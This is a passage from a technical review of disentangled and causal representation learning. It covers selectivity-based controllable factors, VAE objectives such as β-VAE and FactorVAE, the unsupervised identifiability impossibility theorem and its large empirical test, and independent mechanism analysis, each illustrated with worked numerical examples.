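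The old definition is a special case. Let φ be a list of K numbers with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, let all K choices be equally likely, and let A be the size of the change in coordinate k. The ratio inside the logarithm is then K times the old selectivity, so S matches the logarithmic objective of March 2017 up to a constant. For the action that changed two features by 0.9 and 0.1, S is log 1.8, or about 0.59.

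In most of the August experiments, A was instead a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 when the change in the code is exactly φ and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. Suppose the network produces the embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, and each policy changes the code by exactly its embedding. With σ = 1, A is 1 for the matching embedding, 0.135 for its opposite and 0.368 for each of the other two. The average is 0.468, so S is log(1/0.468), or 0.76. With σ = ½, A is smaller for the three embeddings that don't match, and S rises to 1.35.

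### Selectivity and information

Those values have a natural ceiling. Thomas and colleagues proved that average selectivity is a lower bound on the mutual information between the embedding and the resulting state, given the starting state:

I(φ; h′ | h) ≥ E[S(h, φ)].

Mutual information measures how much one learns about φ by seeing where the agent ended up. In the example, the four equally likely embeddings each lead to a different place, so the mutual information is log 4, or 1.386. The two kernels give 0.76 and 1.35, both below this value.

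The proof starts by writing mutual information as an average of relative entropies, each comparing the distribution P of φ once h′ is known with its distribution Q beforehand. Donsker and Varadhan showed that, for any positive function A meeting mild conditions, the relative entropy of P from Q is at least E_P[log A] − log E_Q[A], with equality for the best A. Using the matching score as A turns this expression into selectivity. Selectivity is only a lower bound because a kernel or a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best A. Summed over a whole run, the bound applies to directed information, which Thomas and colleagues describe as a measure of the causal effect of the chosen factors on the states.

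The bound explains why maximising selectivity makes the agent's choices visible in the code, but not why the coordinates should be disentangled. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) points out that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, so maximising it may lead to highly entangled codes. Suppose one policy always moves the small square right and another always moves it up, with equal probability. The result reveals which policy ran, so the information is log 2 in both the code (p, q) and the mixed code (u, v). But S, with the coordinate score, is log 2 for (p, q) and zero for (u, v), so the preference for separate coordinates comes entirely from the choice of A.

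The Gaussian kernel does not express this preference, since it depends only on the distance between the change and the embedding. Rotating the codes and embeddings together preserves every distance, and a flexible decoder can undo the rotation. Work on a closely related objective is consistent with this. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent on a bound of the same log-ratio form, with the exponential of an inner product as the score. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this method recovers the true features up to a linear map, which may still mix them.

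### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

The first test used the 2 × 2 square on a 12 × 12 grid, with actions that moved it up, down, left and right. An autoencoder with directed selectivity and four features learned the square's position without receiving its coordinates. Two features followed the horizontal position and two the vertical, one for each direction of movement, and each policy learned the matching action. If the two horizontal features are mirror images, a step to the right changes both by the same amount, so each can score only one half. The autoencoder could therefore find the coordinates without a perfect score.

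The August paper also tested a version of this environment in which the agent's chosen action sometimes had no effect or was replaced by a random one. Training still recovered both coordinates when this happened up to half the time, although it needed a smaller learning rate.

A second test from March 2017 had eight actions, including two identical ones for moving down, one for moving diagonally, and two that made the square's colour stronger or weaker. The policies began with no preference among the actions, and each soon settled on one. The two identical actions had exactly the same selectivity, so the policy for moving down could use either.

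Another experiment removed the reconstruction error. The scene held two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and the agent could move each digit in four directions. One digit was always odd and the other always even, so that the encoder could tell them apart. For each of the four coordinates, two per digit, at least one feature followed the true value almost linearly. Selectivity is therefore a sufficient learning signal in a simple enough world, although training was slower than with an autoencoder.

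The embedding version was tested on MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, with the agent shown as a red circle in a 64 × 64 pixel image. A second "up" action and a diagonal "down and left" action were added to make the task harder. The learned changes formed four clusters, one each for up, down, left and right. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster, and the diagonal move produced no significant cluster because "down" and "left" already accounted for it. Adding a move's change to a picture's code and decoding the result gave a picture of the agent one step further on. The difference between a start and a goal could also be broken down into a series of moves.

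The clusters separate the directions of movement better than they separate the coordinates. According to the August paper, the last layer of the network that proposes embeddings places the changes at the corners of a hypercube, which is a square when the code is two-dimensional. Right and left are opposite moves, so they must take opposite corners, which leaves the other two for up and down. Every move then changes both coordinates, just as in the mixed code of u and v. The horizontal and vertical directions are at right angles, but the code must still be rotated before each coordinate stands for one factor. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), whose own method in *From Pixels to Factors* comes with an identifiability theorem, say the earlier work had limited success in fully aligning a learned two-dimensional grid with the true one.

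A factor such as the state of a distant switch takes several actions to change, so the policies had to last longer. The 2018 paper moved on to policies that last three steps, and trained another network to predict the final code from the first code and the embedding, accurately enough for the decoder to draw the outcome. In one run in a small maze, the embedding seemed to stand for moving down two squares and then flipping a switch repeatedly. When a random action pushed the agent off the switch, the policy moved it back down and resumed flipping.

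These demonstrations were small, and the evidence for their success comes mostly from plots of the learned features. The only baseline the papers report is a plain autoencoder. The environments also suited the method, because nearly every action changed one coordinate of one object. The results show that selectivity can find factors when the available actions already separate them, but they don't establish the hypothesis's broader claim about environments in general.

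### Unstable training

Thomas and colleagues reported that their algorithm was unstable and had many hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) because the model had so many parts. The network that proposed embeddings suffered from mode collapse, meaning that it produced only some of the possible changes. A factor that the network never proposes gets no policy, so the agent does not learn to control it. Policies that should have remained random often settled on a single action too early.

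They also suspected that the principle itself was too strict, because selectivity penalises any side effect and many useful actions have some. For example, carrying a lamp across a room also moves its light and shadow. They suggested that the separation requirement might need to be relaxed, but did not say how.

Even so, the idea spread quickly. The survey *State Representation Learning for Control* (2018) lists selectivity among the objectives for learning representations from interaction. In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) credit the August paper with the suggestion that interaction is necessary, and prove it for a definition of disentanglement based on symmetries. They argue that different worlds can produce the same still images. For example, an action that changes an agent's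 colour might turn red into green and green into blue, or red into blue and blue into green. Unordered images contain the same three colours either way, so only a record of actions and their results can distinguish the two worlds.

### What the agent cannot control

An agent that learns only from the effects of its own actions may fail to represent anything else. The August paper acknowledges that its method cannot account for changes in the surroundings that happen on their own or are caused by other agents. Training on reconstruction error should at least keep information about the surroundings and other agents in the code, since the decoder needs it to reconstruct the image.

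In *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, Sawada (2018) found that this safeguard was not enough. The 24 × 24 pixel test images showed a square that the agent could move and one or more obstacles that moved at random. A plain autoencoder reconstructed both. The original model, with four features for four actions, reconstructed the square but left out the obstacles, even though Sawada had tuned λ to keep as many objects as possible in the picture. Each feature had to rise steadily as the square moved in one direction, so the features had little capacity left to encode anything else.

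Sawada's remedy was a second encoder and decoder. One pair, f_c and g_c, handles what the agent controls, and the other, f_u and g_u, handles the rest. The two drawings add up to the reconstruction:

x ≈ g_c(f_c(x)) + g_u(f_u(x)).

Selectivity applies only to f_c, but this alone did not work reliably because the sum does not determine which network draws which object. In one environment, the second pair drew the controllable square along with the obstacles. Sawada solved the problem by first training the original model, which ignores obstacles, and then using its weights to initialize f_c and g_c, so that the second pair learns what is left over.

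With this pretraining, the features for the square had absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with the matching coordinate in the first environment, and 0.97 to 0.99 in the second, which had more obstacles. Correlations with the other coordinate stayed below 0.14. Without pretraining, no feature in the first environment had a correlation above 0.5 with the vertical position. Images with similar codes under f_u also tended to have obstacles in similar places. Sawada then gave an agent the task of reaching a goal, where each collision sent it back to the start, and reported that the agent took fewer steps with the separate codes.

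The division is useful, but it does not disentangle the uncontrollable part. Only the reconstruction error trains f_u, and an invertible mixture of the obstacles' coordinates would reconstruct the obstacles just as well. Sawada did find that the coordinates of f_u were close to independent in these tests, but noted that the range of environments was narrow. The more recent method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also leaves some uncontrollable factors unidentified.

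Such factors can matter a great deal to the agent. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) built a small world in which a patch in the corner of the image determines the right action, although no action affects the patch. Its value is random at every step. Pendharkar trained encoders to predict their own next code, and in one version added the task of inferring which action the agent had taken, so as to favour controllable features. A simple classifier reading the patch from the code was right 51% of the time without the added task and 52% with it, where guessing gives 50%. The patch's unpredictability was therefore enough for the encoder to lose it, and the added task did not recover it. The classifier reached 100% when the encoder was trained to reconstruct the image, and also when it was trained with reward labels. Labels for only 2% of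 the steps raised accuracy to 77%.

### The binding problem

Both 2017 papers end with a problem that better training would not fix, which is that each feature has a fixed meaning. If every scene contains one red circle and one green rectangle, feature 3 can always represent the circle's height. But if the number and kinds of objects vary, it is unclear which object feature 3 should describe, or which object its policy should move.

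Bengio and colleagues connect this to the binding problem in neuroscience and cognitive science, which asks how a system represents which properties belong to the same object. Suppose a code has one detector each for red, blue, circle and square. A scene with a red circle and a blue square activates all four detectors, and so does a scene with a red square and a blue circle, so the code cannot distinguish them. Embeddings were partly an attempt to solve this, since a vector can identify an object without giving it a fixed number, but the August paper says that a fundamental problem of representation remains.

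*Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) shows why methods that otherwise come with guarantees fail when a scene contains identical objects. If two identical balls swap places, the picture stays the same, but a code that lists "first ball, second ball" should change. Different latent values then produce the same observation, so no encoder can tell which values produced it. Changes are also hard to follow. Four identical balls at the corners of a square look the same after a quarter turn, so at some point during the turn the encoder must abruptly reassign its coordinates to different balls. An agent that pushed one ball could lose track of which one it had pushed.

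In their experiments, a method that learns from pairs of images before and after a small known change recovered the latent variables almost perfectly when each ball could be identified by its colour. When colours were random, the correlation between its estimates and the true values was at most 1/k for k balls. Their solution gives each object its own slot, a separate vector computed from that object's pixels, and matches the slots before and after each change. Because all slots share one encoder, what it learns from a change to one object also applies to the others, so the method needs only 1/k as many kinds of change.

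Binding is still imperfect in current vision models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure it as the information a representation holds about which objects are present, beyond what the list of properties gives. In the example with the circle and the square, if the two scenes are equally likely, there is one bit of binding information, and the four detectors hold none of it. Huang and colleagues examined vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch, along with one summary vector for the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. A single list of features for the whole scene is therefore a poor guide to which features belong to the particular object an agent needs to act on.

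## From independent mechanisms to statistically independent latents

Many popular objectives for learning factors from unlabelled images push the learned variables towards statistical independence. The ICM principle does not obviously support this, since it allows the factors to be dependent. *Causality for Machine Learning* uses the exogenous noises to make a causal case for independent latent variables, and Schölkopf and colleagues develop this argument further.

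### The argument through the noises

Substituting the assignments of a structural causal model into one another removes the causes one by one, until only noises are left. For the weather stations, altitude := u₁ and temperature := m(altitude, u₂), so temperature equals m(u₁, u₂). A picture that depends on altitude and temperature is therefore a function of the two noises:

x = g(u₁, m(u₁, u₂)) = g̃(u₁, u₂).

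If the mechanism m is unknown, it can be left inside the decoder. The encoder then estimates the noises and the decoder learns g̃, without anyone having to specify the causal graph. Because the noises are independent, the latent variables should have a factorised prior, p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ). If a decoder can reproduce the data from such latents, one may hope that the latents are the noises.

Every step of this argument needs a premise beyond the ICM principle. To begin with, the noises are independent only if the model includes all common causes. The model of the German weather stations, for example, leaves out latitude, which may affect both altitude and temperature. If it does, the noises are dependent, even if the mechanisms of the complete system are independent.

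Another problem is that the latents in this argument are the noises, which are usually not the factors. In the simplified version of the example, the expected temperature at an altitude of a metres is (1200 − a)/20 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The noise u₂ is how much warmer a station is than its altitude predicts, in standard deviations. A reading of 10 °C gives u₂ = 0 at 1,000 metres, but u₂ = −2 at 980 metres, where the expected temperature is 11 °C. The two stations are equally warm but have different values of u₂, so this latent variable does not represent temperature.

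Noises and factors coincide, up to scale, only when no factor causes another. Schölkopf and colleagues note that much of the work on disentanglement concerns this special case. They illustrate why it is too narrow with forks and knives, which tend to appear together but which a good representation should still list separately.

Schölkopf and colleagues themselves reject the last premise, that independent latents which fit the data must be the true noises, for samples from a single unchanging distribution. In that setting, infinitely many solutions produce the same observations. They therefore also want the learned mechanisms to be independent, and suggest looking for mechanisms that stay the same across problems, change only a few at a time, or allow separate interventions. *Causality for Machine Learning* also proposes testing the noises by taking u₁ from one picture and u₂ from another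 and decoding the pair. If the noises are the true ones, the result should look like a real picture, as judged by a second network.

### The loss of a variational autoencoder

Most of the objectives that this argument could justify are variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An ordinary encoder turns a picture into a single code. The encoder of a VAE turns it into a small cloud of codes, a Gaussian distribution q(z | x) with a mean and a variance for each latent variable. The decoder gets a random point from the cloud and tries to rebuild the picture. Training minimises

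E[−log p(x | z)] + E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))].

The first term is the reconstruction error. KL is the relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The KL term pulls the latent distribution for each input towards the prior p(z), which usually consists of independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one.

The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced, multiplies the relative entropy by a number β greater than 1. Experiments suggested that this made the latents more disentangled, but it was unclear why. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by splitting the relative entropy into parts. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of latent j alone. Since the prior is a product,

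log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)],

where everything that appears on the right but not on the left cancels. Averaging over pictures and codes gives

E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and code. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent. The final sum measures how far each latent's marginal distribution is from its prior.

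In an example with two latents, every cloud has a variance of 0.1 in each direction. The cloud centres are Gaussian with variance 0.9, so each latent has variance 1 overall. The table compares a code whose latents are uncorrelated with one whose latents have a correlation of 0.8.

| Term | Uncorrelated latents | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.303 | 1.792 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.511 |
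| Distance of single latents from the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The sums are equal and remain equal when multiplied by β. In this example, the uncorrelated code's only advantage for a β-VAE is that it carries more information for the same penalty, which the model can use to reconstruct the picture.

Raising β also penalises that information. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) attributes the β-VAE's loss of reconstruction quality as it disentangles to this penalty. Its method, FactorVAE, keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds γ times the total correlation. With γ = 3, the penalty in the example is still 2.303 for the uncorrelated code, but rises to 3.835 for the correlated one. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has the same objective, written with β = γ + 1.

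The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every picture in the dataset. FactorVAE shuffles each latent separately across a batch of pictures, which destroys any dependence between latents. It then trains another network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. The better this network does, the more dependent the latents must be. β-TCVAE instead uses a weighted average over the batch, which is slightly biased but needs no extra network.

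### What the inventors claimed

These papers justify their objectives with statistical assumptions and experiments rather than causal mechanisms. Kim and Mnih assume that a fixed number of independent factors generated the data. They acknowledge that this assumption excludes correlated factors and hierarchies of factors, and that it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. They also warn that a low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. For example, an encoder that ignores the picture and always returns the prior has zero total correlation but produces a useless code.

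Chen and colleagues make a stronger empirical claim, that the β-VAE succeeds because it penalizes total correlation. They tested this on drawings of simple shapes and on synthetic faces, with factors sampled independently. Their score, the mutual information gap, compares the two latents that are most informative about a factor. It is the difference in their mutual information with the factor, divided by the factor's entropy. If two latents each hold an equal mixture of position and size, the gap is zero. The β-TCVAE scored higher than the β-VAE, and lower total correlation went with higher scores. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which fits their claim.

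The choice of score matters, however. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that did not encode the orientation of shapes but still got a perfect result on the test proposed by Higgins and colleagues. That test keeps one factor fixed while the others vary, and uses a classifier to identify the fixed one. The model had separate latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size. When all three varied, the classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination.

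### Factors with a common cause

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, gave these methods a causal interpretation that does not require independent factors. They define a disentangled causal process by three kinds of assignment:

C := u_C, zᵢ := mᵢ(Cᵢ, uᵢ), x := g(z, uₓ).

C is a set of common causes, Cᵢ is the part of C that affects factor i, and all the noises are independent. No factor causes another, so the weather stations do not fit this definition, because altitude affects temperature. Suppose a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour are then dependent, but painting an object does not change its shape. The dependence disappears among objects from printers with the same capabilities.

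Suter and colleagues connect the definition to independent mechanisms and to the independently controllable factors of Thomas and colleagues, since each factor can change without affecting the others. But the definition also weakens the case for a factorised prior. If a common cause can make the true factors dependent, independence among the learned variables is no longer evidence that they match the true factors.

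They therefore propose a different measure, the interventional robustness score. To compute it for a learned variable and the factor it should represent, one fixes this factor, sets the other factors to the values that move the learned variable furthest from its average, and records that distance. One then averages the distance over the values of the fixed factor and divides by the largest distance that occurs when nothing is fixed. The score is 1 minus the result.

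For example, let size s and colour c each be −1 or 1, and let the learned variable be s + 0.2c. With s fixed, changing c moves the variable at most 0.2 from its average for that s, while the variable's largest distance from its overall average is 1.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/1.2, or 0.83. An equal mixture, s + c, scores 0.5. Selectivity also measures unwanted side effects, but it averages over the effects of actions, while this score uses the worst case.

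Suter and colleagues compared five methods on pictures of simple shapes, using the settings from the original publications. The β-TCVAE scored highest, at 0.72, followed by a variant of the β-VAE at 0.57, FactorVAE at 0.51 and the plain VAE at 0.33. These results seem to favour penalties on dependence between latents, although the β-TCVAE came last on an older measure, based on how useful each latent is for predicting each factor. This was partly because its developers had not counted shape as a factor when they chose its settings.

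The new score also showed problems that older ones had missed. One learned variable followed the size of the shape closely and ranked in the top 18% and top 33% on two older measures, but it was in the bottom 4% for robustness because moving or turning the shape could also change the variable considerably. Computing the score requires labels for the true factors, so it can be used to evaluate an unsupervised method but not to train it.

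### The impossibility theorem

A perfect score on the training objective would not settle whether the latents are the true ones either. The simplest proof uses two independent standard Gaussians z₁ and z₂, and a generator g that turns them into pictures. Rotate the latents by 45 degrees:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of the original latents is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

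which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so the new latents have the same density. They too are independent standard Gaussians.

If R is the rotation, a second generator, g′ = g∘R⁻¹, turns z′ into exactly the picture that g makes from z. The two models therefore have the same prior and produce the same distribution of pictures, but changing z₁ alone changes both z₁′ and z₂′. An encoder that recovers z₁ and z₂ separately is disentangled if g made the pictures and entangled if g′ did. Since the distribution of pictures is the same in both cases, no method that uses only the pictures can produce a disentangled encoder in both.

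This undermines the last step of the argument from independent mechanisms. Let z₁ and z₂ be the noises for altitude and temperature, each scaled to variance one, and let z₁′ and z₂′ be the rotated latents. A heater changes only z₂, but it changes both z₁′ and z₂′. The rotated latents still have a total correlation of zero, and a suitable decoder can reconstruct the pictures from them just as well. A standard VAE encodes each picture as a Gaussian cloud aligned with the axes, which can favour some rotations over others, but that preference comes from the form of the encoder. Mixing latents from different pictures does not reveal the problem either, because z₁′ and z₂′ are independent, and combining z₁′ from one picture with z₂′ from another therefore produces the same distribution of pictures as before.

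To extend the proof to other continuous distributions, one converts each latent to a standard Gaussian, rotates the resulting vector, and converts back. The conversion is Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(zᵢ)), where Fᵢ(zᵢ) is the probability that latent i is at most zᵢ, and Φ is the same function for a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the small square's horizontal and vertical positions, p and q, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The position (0.5, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.842) on the Gaussian scale. Rotation turns this into (−0.595, 0.595), and converting back gives (0.276, 0.724). If the square moves right to (0.6, 0.8), the new code is (0.339, 0.781). Both coordinates of the code have changed, although only p changed in the square's position. Over the whole dataset, the new coordinates are independent and uniform, like p and q.

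With more than two latents, any orthogonal matrix with no zero entries can replace the 45-degree rotation. There are infinitely many such matrices, and each gives another model in which every latent depends on every true factor.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent sources are in general not identifiable from a nonlinear mixture. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought the problem to the attention of disentanglement researchers. Its theoretical contribution was an explicit construction of latents that are completely entangled with the true ones.

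Their theorem covers only factorised priors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats both this limit and the expectation that a similar result holds for other priors. The weather stations illustrate why it should. If we compute the noises from altitude and temperature, rotate them, and apply the original mechanisms to the result, we get a new "altitude" and "temperature" with the same joint distribution as the real ones, but each mixes the real two. Putting the correct causal model into the prior would therefore not make the factors identifiable.

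### A test with 12,000 models

The theorem shows what could go wrong but not how often it does, so Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models to find out. They used six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE (which penalises correlations between latents) and AnnealedVAE (which gradually lets the code hold more information). They trained each method on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latents, and six scores measured how well they disentangled the factors.

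On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed could score higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. No method was consistently better than the others in the larger study, although Chen and colleagues had described the β-TCVAE as fairly robust to random initialisation.

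Good models exist among the 12,600, but finding them seems to require labels. No score that works without labels, including reconstruction error and total correlation, predicted disentanglement reliably. Locatello and colleagues also tried to transfer good settings from one dataset to another. When they chose settings on the same dataset and by the same score, the model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% when the settings came from a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different as well.

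The penalties did make the randomly drawn codes less dependent, as intended. But in practice researchers use the centre of each cloud as the representation, and the total correlation of the centres generally rose as the penalty grew. Only one version of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between the centres directly, consistently avoided this. Noise can make the random codes much less correlated than the centres. For example, if the centres have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and each cloud has variance 0.9, the random codes have a correlation of only 0.09.

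Locatello and colleagues also tested the common argument that disentanglement lets later programs learn from fewer examples. They compared classifiers trained on 100 and on 10,000 examples and found no reliable advantage for the models with higher disentanglement scores. This result is hard to interpret because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled representations.

The study used a single architecture and fairly simple images, so some of the methods might do better elsewhere. But the data favored these methods in one way. As Suter and colleagues note, benchmarks of this kind often contain every combination of factor values exactly once, which makes the factors independent. If independence were enough to find the factors, the methods should have done well here. I think the dependence on random seeds is more damaging than the theorem, because it shows that the problem arises in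 ordinary training as well as in specially constructed cases.

### When the factors are correlated

Real factors are often dependent, and penalising total correlation can then lead an encoder away from them. In the numerical example, altitude and temperature have a correlation of −0.87. If an encoder recovered them exactly, its latents would have a total correlation of −½ log(1 − 0.75), or 0.69. The encoder could instead scale both factors to variance one and output their sum and difference. These mixtures are uncorrelated and, since they are Gaussian, also independent. Their total correlation is therefore zero, so they incur a smaller penalty than the true factors.

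Frederik Träuble and colleagues studied this problem in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021). They showed that most existing methods fail to disentangle factors that are correlated in the training data, according to *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* by Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023). Komanduri and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the independent prior, which gives substantial probability to combinations that the data hardly ever contain, such as high stations that are also warm. A model with such a prior can therefore fit the data worse if it disentangles the factors.

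Their own method, ICM-VAE, replaces the independent prior with a causal model. It starts from independent Gaussian noises and computes each factor as

zᵢ := exp(aᵢ) uᵢ + bᵢ,

where neural networks compute aᵢ and bᵢ from the direct causes of zᵢ. The law for temperature has exactly this form, with exp(a) = 0.5 and b = (1200 − altitude)/20. ICM-VAE thus learns the factors as well as the noises, which avoids the mismatch in the original argument.

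It also needs much more supervision. The researchers supply the causal graph, label every image with the values of its factors, and assume there are no hidden common causes. They prove that the factors and mechanisms are then identifiable up to order and a rescaling of each factor, if the decoder is smooth and invertible and the labels vary enough.

The experiments used three image datasets, each with four factors: a pendulum with a light and its shadow, water flowing out of a container, and a robot arm that switches on lights. The table gives the median disentanglement score of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison includes iVAE (a VAE whose prior depends on labels) and two earlier causal models.

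| Method | Uses labels | Causal mechanisms | Pendulum | Water | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | No | None | 0.182 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| iVAE | Yes | None | 0.483 | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| CausalVAE | Yes | Linear | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| SCM-VAE | Yes | Nonlinear, additive noise | 0.764 | 0.854 | 0.867 |
| ICM-VAE | Yes | More general nonlinear | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.982 |

Among the methods with labels, those with causal mechanisms did better, and the most flexible mechanisms did best. In the decoded pictures, effects followed the causal graph the researchers had supplied. Changing the pendulum's angle in the code moved the shadow, but changing the shadow did not move the pendulum. The researchers had also specified the factors through the labels, so the experiments show that causal mechanisms help a model represent known factors that depend on one another, which is a different task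 from discovering the factors.

### Why the theorem does not rule out every method

The impossibility proof replaces the generator g with g∘R⁻¹, so it works only if g∘R⁻¹ is also a generator that the data could have come from. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real generators may have structure that a method can use, and they conclude only that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution, even though an entangled one exists.

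One way to get around the theorem is to use richer data. Locatello and colleagues recommend sequences in time, groups of related examples, and records of an agent's actions, for which they cite Thomas and colleagues. The other way is to restrict the generator. Suppose each picture shows two dials and each latent turns one of them. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each new latent turns both dials. A rule that each pixel may depend on only one latent would allow the original generator and exclude the rotated one, so the theorem would no longer apply.

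Such a rule must also hold for the data. A lamp's colour and position both affect the pixels that show the lamp, so applying the same rule to pictures of lamps would exclude the true generator.

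## Factors as independent influences on the observation

Gresele and colleagues proposed independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which requires each of a generator's latent variables to change the observation in a direction orthogonal to the others. The variables may still affect the same pixels. For example, in an image of a lamp on a dark background, a brighter colour lightens the whole lamp evenly, while a small step to the right lightens the right edge and darkens the left edge by the same amount. The dot product of these two changes is zero, so they are orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues based IMA on the ICM principle, after finding that existing tests of that principle do not help when the causes are hidden.

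### Why older criteria fail for hidden causes

IGCI tests whether the density of a cause is unrelated to the slope of the function that produces the effect. In the dimmer example, the test was informative because someone had recorded the dial positions. A latent variable has no recorded values and its scale is arbitrary, so a learner can transform it so that all values between 0 and 1 are equally common. A constant density has zero covariance with any slope, so the IGCI condition holds for every generator, including incorrect ones.

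Such latent variables are also easy to produce. A recipe known as the Darmois construction, after the statistician Georges Darmois, makes them from any data that have a density. It replaces the first observed variable with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases that share the same first value, and so on:

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), …

Each new variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier ones are, so together they are independent.

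One of the simplified weather stations is at 980 metres and has a reading of 10 °C. Its altitude is at the 12th percentile, and its temperature is at the 2nd percentile for stations at that altitude, so y = (0.124, 0.023). Starting with temperature instead gives the 50th percentile for temperature and the 1st for altitude at that temperature, or (0.5, 0.010). Across all stations, the two variables in each pair are independent and uniform. The first pair consists of rescaled versions of the two noises in the causal model, while the second mixes the noises. Neither statistical independence nor IGCI can distinguish the pairs.

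Gresele and colleagues use this construction to prove that adding the IGCI condition does not make independent latents identifiable. They point out a similar weakness in the trace method, a linear relative of IGCI that compares the covariance of the cause with the matrix that acts on it. A learner can always rescale and rotate hidden causes until they are uncorrelated and each has variance one, and the trace condition then holds automatically.

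### Orthogonal influences and the IMA contrast

Gresele and colleagues explain their alternative with a cocktail party, where several people talk at once and microphones record mixtures of their voices. The usual ICM principle implies that what people say has nothing to do with the acoustics of the room or the placement of the microphones. IMA adds that the speakers have not tuned their positions to one another. Each speaker's influence on the recordings is a column of the Jacobian J. The principle requires that, at every z,

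log |det J(z)| = Σⱼ log ‖∂g/∂zⱼ‖.

The determinant is the volume of a box whose edges are the columns. The product of the column lengths is the volume that a box with the same edges would have if all its corners were right angles. Slanting a box reduces its volume, so the two sides are equal only when the columns are orthogonal. The difference between them is the IMA contrast:

c(z) = Σⱼ log ‖∂g/∂zⱼ‖ − log |det J(z)|.

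Averaging c(z) over the latent variables gives a single number for the whole model. It is never negative.

For the map from a radius r and an angle θ to a point on the plane, the Jacobian's columns have lengths 1 and r, and its determinant is r. The contrast is therefore log 1 + log r − log r = 0. For the shear x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂, the columns are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with lengths √2 and 1, and the determinant is 1, so the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. With two latents and two observed variables, the contrast always equals −log sin φ, where φ is the angle between the columns. This angle is 45 degrees for the shear; the contrast would be 0.015 at 80 degrees and 1.75 at 10 degrees.

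Reordering the latents or rescaling each one separately, even nonlinearly, does not change the contrast, because rescaling changes the length of a Jacobian column but not its direction. The definition of identifiability allows exactly these ambiguities. Stretching the latents until they are uniform, the trick that made IGCI fail, does not work here because it leaves the angles between columns unchanged.

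### Which false solutions the contrast excludes

In a Darmois solution, x₁ depends only on y₁, x₂ only on y₁ and y₂, and so on, so the Jacobian of the generator is triangular. The columns of an invertible triangular matrix are orthogonal only if the matrix is diagonal. Each observed variable would then depend on a single latent, and the observed variables would be independent of one another. This is the core of the paper's first theorem. If the true latents are independent, the generator is smooth and invertible with as many outputs as inputs, and at least two observed variables are dependent, then every Darmois solution has a contrast above zero and can be distinguished from any solution with a contrast of zero.

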